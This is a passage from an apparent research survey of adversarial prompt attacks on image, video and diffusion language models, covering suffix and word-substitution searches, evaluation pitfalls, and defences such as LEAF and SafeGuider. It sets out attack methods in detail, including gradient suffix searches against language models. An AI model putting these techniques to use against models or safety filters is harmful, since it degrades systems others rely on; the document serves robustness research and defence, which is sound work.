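When the tree search can only append characters, it does about as well as QF-Attack. The genetic stage causes most of the fall in text similarity, and three hash signs lower it nearly as much as a searched suffix does. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of editing inside the prompt, and it provides little evidence on whether gradients help when both attacks follow the same rules.

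The ATM results also differ from those of Du and colleagues, who reported a text similarity of 0.84 and an FID of 29.65 on long prompts. The FID for clean prompts is the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from how the attack was run. In the new comparison, the long-prompt images produced under each of the four older attacks were slightly closer to real photographs than those from clean prompts, which suggests that the attacks had little effect.

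*CAHS-Attack* calls its method black-box because it needs neither the weights nor the gradients of Stable Diffusion's image generator. The method still needs the text encoder's vectors for every candidate prompt. Anyone who runs the public CLIP model to get those vectors also has its weights and could compute gradients, so the attacker avoids gradients by choice. Against a generator with a secret encoder, the attacker would have to run the search on a substitute encoder, and the resulting prompt might not transfer.

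Gradients thus seem unnecessary for an attack that only has to disrupt a prompt with a few characters, as Zhuang and colleagues' untargeted attacks also suggest. They probably matter more when the goal is specific and the vocabulary is large. In Yang and colleagues' object replacements, for example, a gradient-guided search did far better than a genetic one.

### Attacks on video

A video can fail in a way that a single picture can't: every frame looks right but nothing moves. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, therefore measured content and motion separately. For a video $V$ with frames $V_1,\dots,V_T$, the two scores are

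$$f_{\text{content}}(V)=\cos\big(E_t(c),E_v(V)\big),\qquad f_{\text{motion}}(V)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\rho(V_\tau,V_{\tau+1})$$

$E_t$ and $E_v$ are the text and video encoders of ViCLIP, a video counterpart of CLIP, and $c$ is always the clean prompt. The function $\rho$ measures the strength of the optical flow, which is the estimated movement of each part of the picture between neighbouring frames. The attack lowers one of these scores, and the motion score is lowest when the video is completely still.

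The optical-flow network is differentiable, but neither of the main attacks uses its gradient. They generate videos from many candidate prompts and compare the scores:

- **Substitution.** The attack removes each word in turn to see how much the score falls. Starting with the most important word, it tries dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech and stops once a score drops below a set threshold. It replaces at most three words.
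- **Insertion.** The attack puts one random word before the prompt, tries 64 words from a list of 74,495 and keeps the one that gives the lowest score.

Li and colleagues generated two-second clips from 105 prompts for content and 52 for motion. They also adapted QF-Attack, which adds five characters to the prompt and uses only the text encoder. The table shows how far each attack lowered the score, on a scale of 0 to 100. For QF-Attack, it shows the result from the best of three search methods.

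| Model and encoder | Score | Before attack | Substitution | Insertion | QF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, CLIP | Content | 81.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 3.3 |
| CogVideoX, T5 | Content | 79.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| Open-Sora, T5 | Content | 80.1 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| HunyuanVideo, Llama | Content | 83.0 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 0.8 |
| ModelScope, CLIP | Motion | 45.2 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 5.4 |
| CogVideoX, T5 | Motion | 83.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 6.7 |
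| Open-Sora, T5 | Motion | 67.9 | 48.5 | 62.4 | −1.4 |
| HunyuanVideo, Llama | Motion | 72.1 | 35.5 | 29.9 | −1.4 |

A single inserted word removed almost all motion from the ModelScope and Open-Sora videos. In one CogVideoX example, changing "drinking" to "drink" made a panda disappear from a café scene.

Some edits, however, change the request. The dictionary supplied "package" as a synonym for "boxing", so one prompt became "a kangaroo package with another kangaroo". The most effective inserted words were disproportionately nouns, as in "pomelo a cat eating food out of a bowl". A noun at the start of a prompt can be read as a request for another object.

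Selection accounts for some of the measured effect. The result reported for the insertion attack is the worst of 64 videos. On ModelScope, the content score fell by 11.9 points with eight tries, 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64. Random variation between videos would also make the fall grow with the number of tries. Generating 64 videos from the clean prompt with different seeds and keeping the worst would show how much of the fall depends on the inserted word. Li and colleagues also kept only prompts on which all four models scored well. Some of those high scores may have been lucky, in which case even an unrelated change to the prompt would tend to lower them.

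On ModelScope, a word inserted at the start of the prompt lowered the content score by 25.1 points, and a word at the end lowered it by 20.0. Li and colleagues found this surprising. The reason may be that CLIP's encoder reads left to right, so only a word at the start can alter the vectors of the original words. If so, position should matter less on CogVideoX and Open-Sora, which use T5, because its encoder reads in both directions.

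An attack can also stop the motion without losing most of the content. In a further test on ModelScope, Li and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to a still frame from the clean video:

$$\min_{c'}\ f_{\text{motion}}\big(G(c')\big)-\lambda\cos\big(E_v(V_{\text{still}}),E_v(G(c'))\big)$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8 increased the similarity between the attacked and the clean video from 67.0 to 86.2 out of 100, while the drop in motion score shrank only from 41.8 to 38.4 points. The motion score is an imperfect measure, however, because some prompts on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo lowered it by making the moving object smaller or calming the background, while the object kept moving.

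### Newer text encoders

QF-Attack barely affected the models with T5 or Llama encoders, but that alone doesn't show that these encoders are more robust than CLIP. ModelScope, which has a CLIP encoder and is built on Stable Diffusion, also lost only 3.3 points in content score, so something other than the encoder must explain most of the weak effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that a shift in the text vectors has little to do with what happens in the video. On ModelScope, QF-Attack's three searches moved the prompt's vector by average cosine distances of 0.14 to 0.26, similar to the 0.21 of the insertion attack, but did far less damage. Within each search, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the fall in the content score was at most 0.08. The experiment shows that the size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage, and its direction probably matters more. The text vectors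 still matter, because the prompt influences the video only through them. The comparison with the insertion attack is also uneven, since that attack used 64 videos to choose its word and QF-Attack used none.

Longer prompts may be another reason. QF-Attack worked well on Zhuang and colleagues' simple scenes, but in *CAHS-Attack*'s comparison it hardly changed the CLIP score on long prompts, even on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Many of the video prompts describe whole scenes, such as a cyclist racing through a bustling city on wet pavement, and five extra characters leave most of that description intact.

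HunyuanVideo was the most robust of the four models overall, but it differs from the others in more than its encoder. It has 13 billion parameters and rewrites prompts before using them. Li and colleagues believe the rewriting neutralises the inserted words, but they would need to repeat the attack with rewriting switched off to test this.

Larger encoders also make gradient searches more expensive. Ranking every possible replacement at one position takes one product for each number in the encoder's token table:

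| Encoder | Tokens | Numbers per vector | Products per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1 | 49,408 | 768 | 38 million |
| T5 in CogVideoX | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million |
| Llama in HunyuanVideo | 128,000 | 4,096 | 524 million |

A graphics card can still do this quickly. The forward and backward passes through the encoder add more computation, because the Llama model has eight billion parameters and CLIP's text encoder has little more than a hundred million. A greedy search with 51,200 exact checks therefore takes little computation on CLIP but a great deal on Llama.

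Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX add a further complication because they combine CLIP with T5. An encoder-only attack on such a model needs a joint loss, for example

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i w_i\cos\big(e_i(c),e_i(c')\big)$$

where each $e_i$ is one of the encoders. The attacker has to guess the weights $w_i$, because nothing in the encoders reveals how much the image generator relies on each of them. A suffix that disrupts CLIP may leave T5's description of the scene almost unchanged. The video results can't settle how robust these image generators are, since each adapted attack targeted only one encoder.

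Scoring finished videos avoids having to choose weights, but it is slow. A single video at HunyuanVideo's highest quality can take 50 minutes, so trying 64 words would take more than two days per prompt. Li and colleagues used short, low-resolution clips to save time.

### Text generated by diffusion

Diffusion language models apply a similar idea to text. Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and, over many steps, fills in its most confident predictions while the prompt stays fixed. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with ordinary models of similar size.

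They searched for a suffix $s$ to the prompt $x$ that makes the correct answer $y$ harder to predict:

$$\max_s\ \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[-\sum_{i:\,m_i=1}\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid y_{\setminus m},[x;s],t\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is a random point in the denoising process, $m$ marks the masked tokens of the answer, and $y_{\setminus m}$ is the visible part. The exact gradient of an average over all masks takes too much computation, so each step of the search uses one random $t$ and one random mask. Otherwise the method is greedy coordinate search, with 50 steps and 64 candidate tokens per position. The test used the standard version of the search on the ordinary models. It used 50 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

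| Model | Type | Largest fall in accuracy | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | −0.02 | 2,100 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The suffixes hardly affected the diffusion models, and LLaDA did slightly better with them. Vanishing gradients can't explain this, because LLaDA's gradients were about five times as large as LLaMA-3's and Dream's were close to Qwen2.5's.

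Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure to incoherent gradients, which point in different directions depending on the mask. Suppose that for one replacement token the derivative is +10 with half of the masks and −9 with the other half. Its typical size is 9.5, but its average is 0.5. A search that uses one mask per step gets a large derivative every time, but it has the wrong sign for half of the masks. Averaging over 400 random masks would still leave an error of about 0.48, nearly as large as the average. During the search, the loss rose steadily for each ordinary model but jumped up and down for the diffusion models.

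The jumps in the loss could come from a robust model or from a poor estimate of the gradient, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. If the search also measures the loss with a new mask at each step, the loss will jump even while the suffix improves. Measuring progress with a fixed set of masks would remove this noise, as a fixed seed does for images, and averaging the gradient over many masks would show whether a useful direction exists.

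Low starting accuracy also limits the test. In a larger sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, LLaDA answered 18.5% correctly without an attack and Dream 22.0%, compared with 54.5% for LLaMA-3 and 40.0% for Qwen2.5. Yadav and colleagues count an attack as effective if accuracy falls by at least 20%. If they mean percentage points, LLaDA's accuracy had almost no room to fall that far. They could avoid the problem by repeating the test on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which both diffusion models scored above 80%.

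In discussing the result, Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short gradient-based suffixes of four to eight tokens under this search budget. They did not test longer suffixes, larger budgets or attacks designed for diffusion language models. In their conclusion, they call resistance to gradient-based attacks a universal trait of the architecture, but tests of two models with one kind of search cannot establish that.

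Suffixes made on the diffusion models harmed ordinary models more, lowering their accuracy by 0.12 to 0.15. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show whether the search contributed to this effect. The diffusion models resisted these suffixes but were still vulnerable to ordinary errors. Across 32 kinds and levels of noise, such as typing errors, missing words and look-alike letters, LLaDA's average accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 18.5% to 12.8%, and Dream's from 22.0% to 14.4%.

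## Judging whether the image changed and the intent did not

A generated picture has no answer key, so a claim that an attack succeeded needs evidence about the picture and separate evidence about how readers understand the changed prompt. Yadav and colleagues could count wrong answers without asking anyone because they used trivia questions, which have one. Most studies of image generators check the picture, usually with software, but very few ask anyone to read the prompt.

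### Software and people as judges of the picture

Shahgir and colleagues compared four automatic judges with people. Three raters marked whether each of 200 images from the paper's attacks matched the clean prompt, the target prompt, both or neither. The majority decided whether an image counted as target only, clean only or other. The researchers also asked InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that answer questions about images, whether the image matched each prompt. For CLIP to count an image as showing the target, its score for the target prompt had to be far above its score for the clean prompt.

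| Judge | Agreement with people, three outcomes | Agreement with people, target or not |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 79% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76% | 83% |
| CLIP | 62% | 70% |
| CLIP, higher image resolution | 60% | 68% |

With 200 images, each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so InstructBLIP is clearly better than CLIP but not clearly better than LLaVA-1.5. CLIP also had an advantage in this comparison, because Shahgir and colleagues chose its threshold to fit the same human labels. The raters sometimes disagreed. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

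Errors of this size can distort a success rate. Suppose a judge is right about 70% of images and errs at the same rate in both directions. Even if no attack worked, the judge would report success for 30% of the images. If an attack counts as successful only when the judge reports success on at least three of five images, the false success rate drops to 16%. Under the same rule, a judge that is right 86% of the time has a false success rate of 2%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a judge that mistakes a tent for a cabin in one image will probably do so in the next.

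Shahariar and colleagues used a CLIP threshold to judge 21,000 images from attacks on different word classes. The threshold, 3.41, seems to correspond to the 0.0341 that Shahgir and colleagues found best for the higher-resolution CLIP, the judge whose results matched human judgments least. Two annotators also checked 15 prompt pairs per class. For each pair, they looked at seven images and decided whether at least four closely matched the target prompt and whether at least four matched the clean one. The table shows the unrestricted attacks, in which the suffix could contain the target word.

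| Word class | Target, by CLIP | Target, by people | Clean prompt, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Proper noun | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Adjective | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Verb | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Numeral | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Adverb | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

People reported more success than CLIP for five of the six classes, even though the automatic rule was more lenient in one respect. It counted a pair as a success if any of five attacks worked, while the annotators saw only one set of images. If that set came from the best of the five attacks, the two rules are closer. Otherwise, CLIP must have missed many successes. The low success rate for adverbs also suggests that CLIP rarely reports a success that did not happen. If CLIP misjudged 30% of images at random, the best-of-five rule would produce a 49% success rate even if no attack worked.

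The samples are too small to measure the gap for any one class. The noun figure of 0.87 is 13 of 15 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.98, which includes CLIP's 0.65. Shahariar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the automatic and human rates. They calculated it from six class averages, so it shows that CLIP ranks the word classes much as people do, but it is weak evidence of whether CLIP is right about a particular picture.

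The last two columns don't support Shahariar and colleagues' claim that suffixes often fuse the original content with the new. A fused image, such as a swan that is half black and half white, should lead annotators to tick both boxes or neither. But for every class except numerals, the two rates add up to exactly 1, as they would if nearly every pair had ended up as either the original or the target. This doesn't rule fusion out, because cases with both ticks and cases with none could cancel out in the averages.

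### When CLIP judges an attack on CLIP

An attack on CLIP's text encoder does not directly corrupt a CLIP score against the clean prompt, because the suffix is not used in that calculation. But the CLIP model that computes the score has the same weaknesses as the generator. CLIP treats a sentence somewhat like an unordered bag of words, so it may give a high score to a picture with the right objects in the wrong roles. It would also have trouble detecting a changed adverb, since its vectors for prompts that differ only in an adverb are close together.

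The problem is worse when the changed prompt itself becomes the reference. Shahariar and colleagues also report a semantic shift rate, where $\text{CS}$ is the CLIP score, $x$, $x'$ and $x_t$ are the images from the clean, changed and target prompts, and $c$, $c'$ and $c_t$ are those prompts:

$$\text{SemSR}=\frac{\text{CS}(x',c')-\text{CS}(x,c)}{\text{CS}(x_t,c_t)-\text{CS}(x,c)}$$

The numerator compares the attacked image with the attacked prompt, so it depends on how CLIP encodes the suffix meant to mislead it. The denominator is the difference between two ordinary match scores, such as 0.30 and 0.29, so a tiny change in either score can make the ratio several times larger or reverse its sign. Across the six word classes, this measure had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.13 for unrestricted attacks and −0.18 for restricted ones).

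ATM's evaluation has another risk because Du and colleagues used the same CLIP classifier to guide the search and judge the result. Yang and colleagues judged their results with a separate object detector.

Some newer work still relies on CLIP scores alone. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, attacked the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and scored the pictures with a different, smaller CLIP model. The scoring model is therefore not the one attacked, but it is still closely related to it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compares CLIP scores before and after everyday disturbances to the prompt and reports only slight instability, with some models matching the text as well as before or better. Those disturbances were not found by searching for the worst case, and without human ratings it is hard to tell whether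 the generators are robust or the CLIP score is insensitive to the changes.

*Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes checking whether a judge's verdicts stay consistent when the generator uses other random seeds, and whether two images that look nearly identical get nearly the same score. If a judge's score moves by 0.02 after an invisible change to the pixels, a fall of 0.02 after an attack is not evidence that the image matches the prompt less well.

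### Text similarity with opposite meanings

Most studies report text similarity for the prompt, but they disagree about whether it should be high or low. Du and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence that the request was preserved, while *CAHS-Attack* treats low similarity as evidence that the attack worked. The 0.185 that CAHS-Attack reaches on short prompts suggests that the request has been lost, by Du and colleagues' standard. ATM's 0.84 on long prompts indicates a weak attack by the standard of *CAHS-Attack*.

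The two papers also give different values for ATM on short prompts, 0.72 and 0.522. The images seem to be the same, since the reported FIDs are 30.09 and 30.092. Two separately generated sets of 50,000 images would be unlikely to have such close FIDs, though the newer paper may have reused the older FID.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the papers compare different vectors. *CAHS-Attack* uses the output of CLIP's text encoder. Du and colleagues write that they used CLIP's "word embedder", which could mean the whole encoder or just the table of token vectors used in the encoder's first step. In the table, "photo" has the same vector whatever surrounds it, so every unchanged word raises the similarity. But one new word can change the encoder's output, which summarizes the whole prompt.

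A simplified case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that all token vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to one another, and that a prompt of $n$ tokens gains $m$ new ones. If the similarity compares the averages of the token vectors, it is

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

Adding two tokens lowers the similarity to 0.85 for a five-token prompt but only to 0.98 for a 50-token prompt, whatever the new tokens mean, so long prompts would look better preserved simply because they are long. Similarity computed from the encoder's output has no such fixed dependence on length. Calculating both versions of the similarity on the same published prompts would show whether this difference explains the gap between 0.72 and 0.522.

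Even an agreed formula would not settle what a reader understands. An encoder-only attack assumes that the encoder misreads the prompt, so the same encoder cannot also certify what the prompt means. The number becomes informative only alongside a human reading:

| What a reader says | High text similarity | Low text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | The encoder kept the request; a wrong picture points to the generator | The encoder misread the prompt |
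| Different request | The encoder missed a real change | The encoder noticed a new request |

Many real cases fall in the bottom row. Prompts built from the same sentence template can have similar text vectors even when their subjects differ, so high similarity is weak evidence that the subject is unchanged.

Prompts with few edited characters can also lose their original meaning. CAHS-Attack's example "bic)cle" is still readable, but its budget of three replaced characters is enough to replace every letter of "ant", leaving nothing to identify the animal. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, earlier work found that changing one character can turn a word into a different word, and the generator then correctly draws the new object. They therefore prohibited edits that create a new English word. They also chose character edits over word replacements because of evidence that replacements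 often change the meaning, as one study they cite found in 56.5% of its own attacks.

Their training experiments, which taught CLIP's text encoder to give edited and clean sentences the same vector, indirectly support the rule. When the edits could create new words, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, and the rule prevented most of this loss. Accuracy may have fallen because some edits changed the meaning, so the encoder learned to ignore real differences. Even with the rule, a reader may not be able to recover the damaged word.

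### Did the generator fail or obey?

Shahgir and colleagues' suffix for turning a backpack into a cabin includes "cottages", so the generator may simply have drawn something the prompt named. Their suffix for turning a guitar into a piano contains the word "piano". In Shahariar and colleagues' examples, a suffix meant to turn blue graffiti pink includes "sakura", the Japanese word for cherry blossom, and one meant to make a walking polar bear lie down includes "lounging". Yang and colleagues call their results "cheating suffixes" because they often contain words related to the target.

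Shahariar and colleagues also took several suffixes and generated an image from each token on its own. Some of these single tokens produced the target content, which suggests that part of the suffix worked as an ordinary instruction.

That accounts for the cabin but not for the missing backpack. A person who reads the whole prompt would probably expect a backpack, and perhaps a cottage as well, so a picture of only a cottage is still wrong. The appearance of the new object and the disappearance of the old one therefore need separate counts. Because Stable Diffusion often omits one of two objects anyway, the fair control is a plain prompt that names both:

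$$\text{excess omission}=P(\text{no backpack}\mid\text{suffix})-P(\text{no backpack}\mid\text{"a backpack and a cottage"})$$

If the backpack disappears equally often in both cases, the search has rediscovered a common fault that occurs without an attack. Yang and colleagues observed that simply appending the target word does not work, which suggests a positive difference, but they give no rate.

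Researchers have replied to the objection by restricting the vocabulary. The results depend on how strict the restriction is:

| What the suffix may not contain | What happened |
|---|---|
| The target word and its fragments (Shahariar and colleagues) | Human-rated success for nouns fell from 0.87 to 0.73 |
| The single token for the target word (Shahgir and colleagues) | The search used synonyms or spelled the word in pieces, such as "cast le", and worked as well as before |
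| The target word and the 20 nearest tokens (Yang and colleagues) | 81.8% success, with related words such as "buick" for a car |
| Anything but ASCII character tokens (Shahgir and colleagues) | The suffix could still remove an object but could not put a chosen one in its place |

Yang and colleagues' filter is less strict than it sounds, because it measures closeness between token vectors, and a brand of car can lie outside the nearest 20 tokens. Zhang, Wang and Liu banned words close in meaning to the target, and about a third of their five-token attacks still worked. This result is better evidence that a suffix can add content without naming it, although a list of banned synonyms does not cover every association.

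The attacks restricted to ASCII characters most clearly separate a failure to follow the prompt from a change in the prompt's meaning. Stray punctuation gives a reader no reason to drop the young man from "a snake and a young man", so his disappearance from the image is a failure to follow the prompt. Replacement attacks are harder to interpret. Part of their success comes from the model correctly following a strange prompt, but how much is unknown because nobody asked readers how they understood the full prompts.

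### What a sound test needs

A convincing experiment would compare three versions of each prompt: the clean one, the one from the search, and one with random edits of the same size. It could run as follows:

1. Each reader sees only one version of a prompt and describes what the picture should show, without knowing how anyone produced the text.
2. The researchers keep the attacks for which most readers describe the same content as for the clean prompt, and report how many they discarded.
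3. They generate images for all three versions from the same new seeds, which the search has not used.
4. Other people judge the images against the clean request without knowing which version produced them.

If 60% of images are wrong for attacked prompts, 15% for randomly edited prompts and 10% for clean prompts, the attack's search accounts for $60-15=45$ percentage points and ordinary fragility to edits accounts for $15-10=5$. The random edits need as many tries as the search, because picking the worst of many results raises the share of wrong images by itself.

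A result for one prompt is more reliable when it is measured over more seeds. If a prompt produces wrong images half the time, the measured share of wrong images has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five images, 16 with ten and 5 with 100. Averages over many prompts are more stable, but a claim about a particular suffix needs many images.

The clean failure rate can be high even for simple prompts. For 42 of the 100 target prompts in Shahgir and colleagues' two-way test, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the requested scene in less than 90% of images without any attack. These failures matter most when judging attacks that only remove content, because a missing object can look like a successful attack. They are mistaken for successful replacement attacks less often, because a model that omits a requested swan will rarely draw a horse by accident.

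This control is still necessary with newer models. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and two Janus Pro models on prompts for one simple geometric shape in a given position, and all of them had difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from reference images and described the generated images, so some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

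*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) has people judge such failures. Users of ten text-to-image models had five attempts at writing a prompt that would reproduce a goal image. Judges decided whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image the model generated from it. This method captures failures on prompts that people really write, but it probably overstates them because the users wrote each prompt while looking at the goal image.

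*WISE* (2025), a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, is a practical model for using seeds and raters, though it involves no attacks. It repeats the evaluation with five seeds, reports narrow confidence intervals, and has five people rate each image in a human check of two generators.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), from a neighbouring field, provides the best example of blind testing for unchanged meaning. It studies images of exercises altered to defeat AI systems but remain readable for students. Three annotators compared all 300 pairs of clean and altered images in random order, without knowing which image was altered or what wrong answer the alteration was meant to produce. They judged the content to be the same in 97.8% of their answers, excluding "unsure". In a separate test, educators saw either the clean or the altered version of a question, never both. That design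 would suit prompts better, because a reader who sees both versions side by side can easily dismiss the suffix as noise.

No attack study discussed so far meets all the conditions:

| Study | People judged pictures | People read the changed prompts | Random edits | Images per prompt or suffix | Failure rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Unclear for the success rate | Not in the preprint's main results |
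| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for clarity | No | 100 | For five categories |
| Shahgir and colleagues | 200 images | No | No | 5 | Can be derived from their data |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 100 | Yes, by object detector |
| Shahariar and colleagues | 15 pairs per class | No | One example | 7 | For numerals only |
| *CAHS-Attack* | No | No | No | 50 per class | CLIP score only |

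Liu and colleagues come closest, but they judged each picture against the new prompt, which avoided the question of whether the intent had changed. The missing reading test would not take much work. With 100 prompts in three versions and five readers for each version, it would need 1,500 short answers, while the three annotators in *Fighting Fire with Fire* made 900 judgments.

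## Tests of defences

Most defences for text-to-image models were not designed for attacks that remove a subject, such as a man, from the picture. Zhang and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2024 and found many methods for handling prompts that name several objects and for blocking unsafe images, but they described robustness to ungrammatical prompts with subtle noise as underexplored. Of three defences that researchers have tested since, LEAF addresses such prompts directly. SafeGuider and TEA target unsafe content, so their results are only indirect evidence about harmless changes.

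### Cleaning the prompt

A spelling corrector runs before the text encoder and needs no access to the model's weights, so it can be used with any generator. It is useful against attacks that misspell words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let an attack on Stable Diffusion edit two characters, it changed "grizzly" to "griezly" and "stands" to "stan3s", and a corrector should repair both.

Other edits are harder to undo. The same search produced "a scop sign", and "scop" is one edit away from "stop", "shop" and "scope", so the corrector has to choose by context. A meaningless suffix has no correct spelling, so if the corrector replaces a five-character string with the nearest English word, it adds a new request to the prompt instead of removing the attack. The corrector could also damage ordinary prompts that contain artists' names or invented words.

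Spelling correctors miss fluent edits, such as ATM's replacement of "peak" with "peafowl", because the new words are spelled correctly. Software that rewrites the whole prompt might flag "peafowl" as out of place in a description of a mountain, but it might just as well treat the bird as intended.

There is little direct evidence on whether correcting or rewriting prompts stops these attacks. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and other researchers showed that attackers could easily break correctors, which had seemed a sufficient defence for language models. Nobody has tested Li and colleagues' idea that prompt rewriting protected the video model HunyuanVideo. A direct test would be to pass published attack prompts and their clean versions through a corrector and a rewriter, then compare the resulting images with those generated from the unprocessed text.

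### A more robust text encoder

LEAF, short for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning, retrains CLIP's text encoder. The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. With $f_0$ for the original encoder and $f_\theta$ for the new one, Abad Rocamora and colleagues minimise

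$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{c_i':\ d_{\text{Lev}}(c_i,c_i')\le k}\ \big\|f_0(c_i)-f_\theta(c_i')\big\|^2$$

The inner maximum looks for the most damaging edit to caption $c_i$. The outer minimum teaches the new encoder to give the edited caption the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. Training uses $k=1$, a single edit, and treats each caption as follows:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption and put a space at each, which gives 50 versions.
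2. Run the encoder on all of them and keep the position with the largest loss.
3. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most damaging one.
4. Adjust the encoder's weights by gradient descent, so that this version's vector moves towards the original clean vector.

LEAF's search needs no gradient. It checks the same number of versions for every caption, so a graphics card can process a batch of 128 captions together. On a small CLIP model, one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 and 118.2 seconds for two settings of Charmer, an earlier attack that checks every position in the text. Encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust. Full training makes 30 passes through 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At these speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF's search and nearly 26 days with the slower Charmer setting.

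In a test on classifying news articles, training the text encoder on the most damaging edits found by a search defended it better than training on random edits. One edited character cut accuracy to 44.5% with the original encoder, compared with 54.4% after training on random edits and 63.2% after training on the worst edits from the search.

The new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's output, so developers can put it into an existing generator. An unedited caption is also within the allowed distance, so its new vector can be no further from the original vector than that of the worst edited caption. The generator therefore receives nearly the input it learned to use. However, the loss covers only CLIP's summary vector, so developers can tell whether the vectors at the other positions stay close enough only by checking the generated images.

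For the image test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used captions from MS-COCO and ran Charmer separately against each encoder, so the prompts used to test LEAF were chosen to defeat it. The attack used only the encoder and minimised text similarity. The table gives the CLIP score between the image and the clean caption, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edited characters | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
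|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

LEAF lowers the score on ordinary prompts only slightly, which supports replacing the original encoder with it, but its protection is partial. Across the eight attacked cases, LEAF recovers between 11% and 34% of the score that the original encoder loses. With one edit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gain is slightly smaller than the loss on clean prompts. On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, LEAF scored a little lower than the original with one edit (30.4 against 30.7), although its images were closer to the reference photographs.

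LEAF improved the encoder's vectors far more than the pictures. With one edit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, average text similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.87, while the CLIP score rose by less than half a point. This is perhaps partly because LEAF repairs the summary vector better than the other vectors the generator uses.

In the image test, an edit was valid only if it left fewer English words in the prompt than before, a rule meant to preserve meaning. Every edit therefore broke a word, which is the kind of damage a spelling corrector is designed to find. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LEAF with other encoders but not with a corrector, so it is unclear which would protect the images better. They also did not study changes to whole tokens. A suffix of five unrelated words, the kind that replaces one object with another, is a far larger change than LEAF's training covers.

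### Detecting and repairing a suspicious prompt

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the encoder unchanged and inspects its output. It uses the vector of the end marker, the token that closes the prompt, because that vector summarises everything before it. In every prompt examined, the end marker drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. This is weak evidence for the choice, since CLIP's encoder processes tokens from left to right and no earlier token can draw on the whole prompt. The paper's comparison of vectors is more informative. On a measure of the distance between two sets of vectors, ordinary captions were 0.993 from prompts with injected symbols, but only 0.496 from unsafe prompts in natural language.

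A small three-layer network turns the end marker's vector into a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues built it from 9,275 ordinary captions, 8,585 unsafe prompts with disguised wording and 2,000 with injected symbols, and held back about a fifth for testing. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator. For the rest, SafeGuider looks for a safer version:

1. Remove each token in turn and record how much the safety score improves.
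2. Rank the tokens by this improvement.
3. Try removing combinations of tokens with a beam search that keeps the six best candidates and goes up to 25 steps deep.
4. Select a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker vector still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with that of the submitted prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the recogniser missed at most 5.5% of the unsafe prompts in any test set, including prompts from attacks that its training data did not cover. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of MS-COCO captions, and the average CLIP score for these captions stayed at 28.41. GuardT2I, an earlier text filter, refused 48% of the same captions. The repair step was less complete than the detection step and removed 82% to 93% of the nudity that a detector had found in the original model's images. The whole system added about 12 seconds to the 65 seconds that each prompt took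 without it.

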